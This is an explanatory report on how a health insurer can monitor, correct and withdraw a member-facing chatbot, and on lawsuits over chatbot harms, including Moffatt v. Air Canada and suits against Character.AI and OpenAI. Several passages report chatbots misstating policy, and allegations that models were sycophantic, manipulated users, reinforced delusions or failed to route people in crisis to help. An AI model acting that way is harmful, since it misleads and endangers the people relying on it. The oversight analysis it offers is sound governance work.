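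These logs contain diagnoses, and members may not expect anyone to read them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The insurer can avoid surprising its members by stating beside the typing box that trained staff read some conversations to check the answers. It should remove names before review, use its own employees where it can, and record who opened each conversation.

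### What a random sample can and cannot show

Reviewers should read whole conversations, because a chatbot that gives way on the sixth message looks fine on the first. Suppose they read 3,000 conversations, chosen at random from the year's 1,000,000, and find no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample of *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

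*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If reviewers find no serious failures in 3,000 chatbot conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no failures less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An insurer whose chatbot handles a million conversations a year could therefore still have up to about 1,000 serious failures annually.

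| Conversations read, with no serious failure | Upper bound | Failures a year still possible | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | 25,000 hours |

The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they notice only 80%, the bound rises to 1 in 800, or 1,250 failures a year. If they notice every failure and find one serious one in the 3,000, the best estimate is about 333 a year, with an upper bound of nearly 1,600.

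Random sampling is therefore useful for estimating common errors, but it can't reliably rule out rare, severe ones. In the earlier hypothetical, 500 conversations a year might contain a sign of suicidal thoughts. A random sample of 3,000 would include only one or two of them. If the chatbot mishandled a tenth of the 500, there would still be about an 86% chance that the sample contained none of the mishandled conversations.

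For harms like these, the insurer should search for the relevant conversations and read all of them. At ten minutes each, 500 conversations take about 83 hours. The search will miss people who express distress in unusual ways, so the random sample is still a useful check. The insurer can also test the chatbot on thousands of invented crisis conversations without waiting for a member to be in danger.

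A sample spread evenly over the year amounts to 250 conversations a month. If a model update introduces a fault into 1 in 1,000 conversations, a month's sample has only a 22% chance of including an affected conversation. The insurer should read far more conversations in the days after an update and fewer in months without one.

### Complaints and transfers to staff

Complaints are easy to collect, but they over-represent some errors. If a health insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a member that a treatment is covered, the member will receive a bill and complain. A member wrongly told that the plan excludes a treatment may never find out. The insurer should therefore have software recheck every "not covered" answer against the plan each night, and have staff examine the mismatches first.

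Clerks who take over conversations from a chatbot see its errors early. Each transfer screen could have a single button for "the chatbot was wrong", with a space for the correct answer. Clerks won't use it if it takes two minutes and their manager counts calls per hour.

A fall in transfers may mean that the chatbot is solving more problems, or that a redesign has hidden the button for reaching a person. To find out which, the insurer could call 50 members each month who had ended a conversation without a transfer and ask whether they got what they needed.

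### When to narrow or withdraw the chatbot

The insurer should decide in advance which findings will require switching off a function, and authorize someone on duty to do it without a meeting. The thresholds here are again invented.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One wrong "not covered" answer that may have kept someone from care | Stop answers about that treatment the same day and look for other members who received it |
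| One member in crisis whom the chatbot failed to transfer | Send all such conversations straight to staff until the team finds the cause |
| Nine or more errors in a weekly sample of 200 coverage answers | Send coverage questions to staff |
| A new model version that nobody has retested | Return to the old version, or close the function if the supplier has retired it |
| No trained staff available to take transfers | Close the chatbot and show emergency and contact numbers |

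At the usual error rate of 2%, a weekly sample of 200 contains four errors on average. It reaches the threshold of nine by chance only about 2% of the time, which causes roughly one false alarm a year. If the error rate rises to 5%, each sample has about a two-thirds chance of raising the alarm, so the insurer would probably know within two weeks. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but would close a working service more often.

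Restoring an earlier version of a chatbot takes time. OpenAI needed about a day to do so with GPT-4o, and the insurer depends on a supplier. The insurer should therefore rehearse a withdrawal and have enough staff to answer the calls that follow.

### Telling people who received a wrong answer

Fixing the chatbot does not help members who have already acted on its answer. In the earlier hypothetical, the chatbot wrongly told 30,000 members that their plan no longer covered an asthma inhaler. The insurer can search its logs for that answer, check which of those members have not refilled a prescription, and call them first. It can send the rest a written correction that gives the right answer and explains what to do next.

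A message headed "your asthma inhaler" could reveal a diagnosis to anyone who shares the member's phone or letterbox. A neutral notice that directs the member to their secure account is safer. Some people will have asked the chatbot without logging in, and the insurer can reach them only by posting the correction on the plan page and in the chat window for several months.

The insurer also has to decide who bears the loss. Honouring all 1,500 false promises of coverage in the earlier example would cost it up to $1.8 million a year. That is a large sum, but if the insurer doesn't pay it, the members must, and they cannot fix the chatbot. Money is a poorer remedy for a member who went without treatment. That member needs an appointment quickly, and more time to appeal if the deadline has passed.

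### Access for outside researchers

Outside testers sometimes find failures that a company's own monitoring missed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cites an October 2026 assessment in which the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional.

Researchers can do much of this work without seeing anyone's conversations. The insurer could give them a test copy of the chatbot with invented members and plans, and promise not to cut off their access over an unwelcome result. Some questions, such as whether people become more dependent on the chatbot over months, require real records. For those, the insurer could ask members for permission, remove their names, and let approved researchers study the records on its computers without copying any of them. Removing names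 doesn't make the records safe to publish, because a rare disease and a home town may be enough to identify someone.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot's mistakes came from a dispute with Air Canada over less than a thousand dollars. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that he could travel first and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

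The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered the customer a $200 coupon, which he declined. He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

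The correct page on Air Canada's website did not help its defence, because the airline did not explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot or why customers should check one part of the website against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It therefore held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss to someone entitled to rely on it. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, roughly the discount he had missed, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

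The ruling has limited legal force. It does not bind other courts, and the tribunal hears claims only up to C$5,000. Air Canada also supplied little evidence. For instance, it relied on a contract term without producing the relevant part of the contract. A better-prepared company might have a stronger defense, and a court might treat a written insurance plan as overriding anything a chatbot said about it. Still, the reasoning fits the insurer closely, because its members also ask a chatbot on the company's own site about the company's own rules, and a link to the full plan may not excuse a wrong summary.

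### The lawsuits over deaths and injuries

The American cases against Character.AI and OpenAI involve far graver harm, including suicides and killings. Courts have not established most of the facts, so the accounts below are allegations. Plaintiffs rely mainly on three legal theories, and many combine them in one suit.

| Theory | What the claimant must broadly show | Typical allegation | Status in December 2026 |
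|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous and its design caused the injury | The chatbot encouraged dependence and reinforced delusions | One case passed an early test, then settled; the California cases are pending |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn of it | The company presented the chatbot as safe | As above; OpenAI disputes any such duty in the Florida State University case |
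| Negligence | The company owed reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury | It released the model despite internal warnings, or ignored a flagged account | Pending |

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early test case, concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old user of Character.AI. Mondaq reports that in May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the design and warning claims proceed but left open whether the chatbot was a "product". George Mason University (2026) notes that in July 2025 the court refused the defendants' request for an immediate appeal. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the design was defective or a warning was missing.

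Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and cited high development costs. The lawsuits may therefore have been only part of the cause. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people it has injured may have to share its remaining assets with other creditors.

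Most of the cases against OpenAI are in California. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that their complaint alleges OpenAI had technology that could stop dangerous conversations or send them for human review, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not for conversations about self-harm. Seven more suits followed in November, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

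In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge there could soon be 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The cases were still pending on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families' arguments. In a separate federal case over two deaths, a judge refused in April to dismiss the suit or pause it for the state proceedings. That ruling was procedural and does not show that ChatGPT caused either death.

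Two recent suits are closer to the insurer's situation. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by planning a reduction in her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. An insurance chatbot that tells a member her medicine isn't covered could contribute to a similar delay without giving any medical advice.

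### A duty to warn someone other than the user

In shooting cases, "failure to warn" can mean something quite different from a missing on-screen notice. Tiru Chabba's widow sued OpenAI after a gunman killed him and another person at Florida State University in April 2025. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* lists negligence, defective design and failure to warn among her claims. OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

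In September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case. It argued that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, with some exceptions, such as for therapists in some states whose patients threaten an identifiable person. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes would have made no difference here, because the gunman would have been the one reading it.

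A company will find it harder to argue that it could not have known about a danger once its own monitoring has flagged it. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that the company did not tell the authorities. Michigan Public (2026) reported the first seven suits in April. Later suits allege that officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the account, which OpenAI disputes, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

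A company should not report every flag to the police, because most flags can be false alarms. Suppose ten of the insurer's 1,000,000 conversations a year reveal a real plan to hurt someone, and a detector finds nine of them but also flags 0.1% of the others (invented figures). The detector would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be genuine. Sending every flag to the police would expose about a thousand innocent people's medical conversations. Instead, trained staff should read each flag the same day and apply a written standard for contacting the authorities. Nobody whose job is to protect the company's image should be able to overrule them.

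### Free speech and platform immunity

Companies have also argued that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defence remained available, but the case then settled. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in the Florida State University case, and in October Chabba's widow urged the court to reject that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

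Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for content that other people create, and has long been the main legal defence for social media companies. It fits chatbots poorly because a chatbot writes its own replies. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, but higher courts may yet disagree. Even then, Section 230 would do little to protect an insurer whose chatbot misstates the insurer's own rules.

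### States and the Federal Trade Commission

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and of marketing it as safe and reliable, including for children.

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text. Their main allegation is that OpenAI engaged in deception by making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite the app's age rating and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. They also allege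 that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims and could disagree.

A claim of deception is based on the difference between what a company told the public and what it knew. A state bringing such a claim may not need to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, which is often the hardest part of a family's case. An advertisement promising "instant, accurate answers" is therefore a legal risk for the insurer as well as a bad influence on members.

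The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 and ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to supply information. The orders do not accuse anyone of breaking the law, because the FTC issued them under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Its questions include how companies make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. They cover practices before and after release, and DLA Piper (2025) expects the answers to inform later policy or enforcement. A company should be able to answer such questions about its own chatbot even without an FTC order.

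### Whether a warning has protected a company so far

Warnings have helped a chatbot company defend itself in court at least once. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the statement was false and that its terms warned users that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable" (Ballard Spahr, 2024). A Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. One reason was that, given the warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The court also found that Walters had not shown fault or any damages, so OpenAI could have won without the warnings.

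The insurer should not expect the same result. Defamation depends on whether readers would take a statement as fact, and the journalist did not believe this one. A member who asks her insurer's chatbot about her own plan has every reason to believe the reply. *Moffatt* is the closer comparison, and in that case even a link to the correct rule did not protect the airline. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes that disclosure appears to offer limited protection. It adds that courts have punished lawyers for filing citations invented by AI, treating this as a professional's failure to check. Health plan members have no such duty.

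None of the injury cases described here has produced a final ruling on whether a warning was adequate. Even an adequate warning would not by itself defeat the design claims in states where a warning cannot replace a reasonably safe design.

### What a record of review can do for or against a company

In an American lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other. These may include a company's safety evaluations and red-teaming results, which come from testers deliberately trying to make a system fail. Such records can help either side. If the insurer's file shows that it found the approval error in March, closed the function that day and wrote to the affected members within a week, the insurer has good evidence of reasonable care. If it instead shows that a tester reported the error in March and a manager marked it "monitor", the insurer has documented its own negligence.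 The allegations about GPT-4o's release and the Tumbler Ridge account both concern warnings that employees supposedly gave and executives supposedly disregarded.

Negligence and failure-to-warn claims usually cover dangers that a company should have known about, so the managers who decide it is safer not to look for problems, or not to write them down, are taking a risk. Involving lawyers may keep some legal advice confidential, but generally not the underlying facts.

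Fixing a fault is less risky than those managers may fear. In US federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a repair after an injury to prove negligence or a product defect. The claimant may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. State rules vary. The insurer therefore has little legal reason to leave a dangerous answer in place until a case ends, and the delay could hurt the next member who asks the question.
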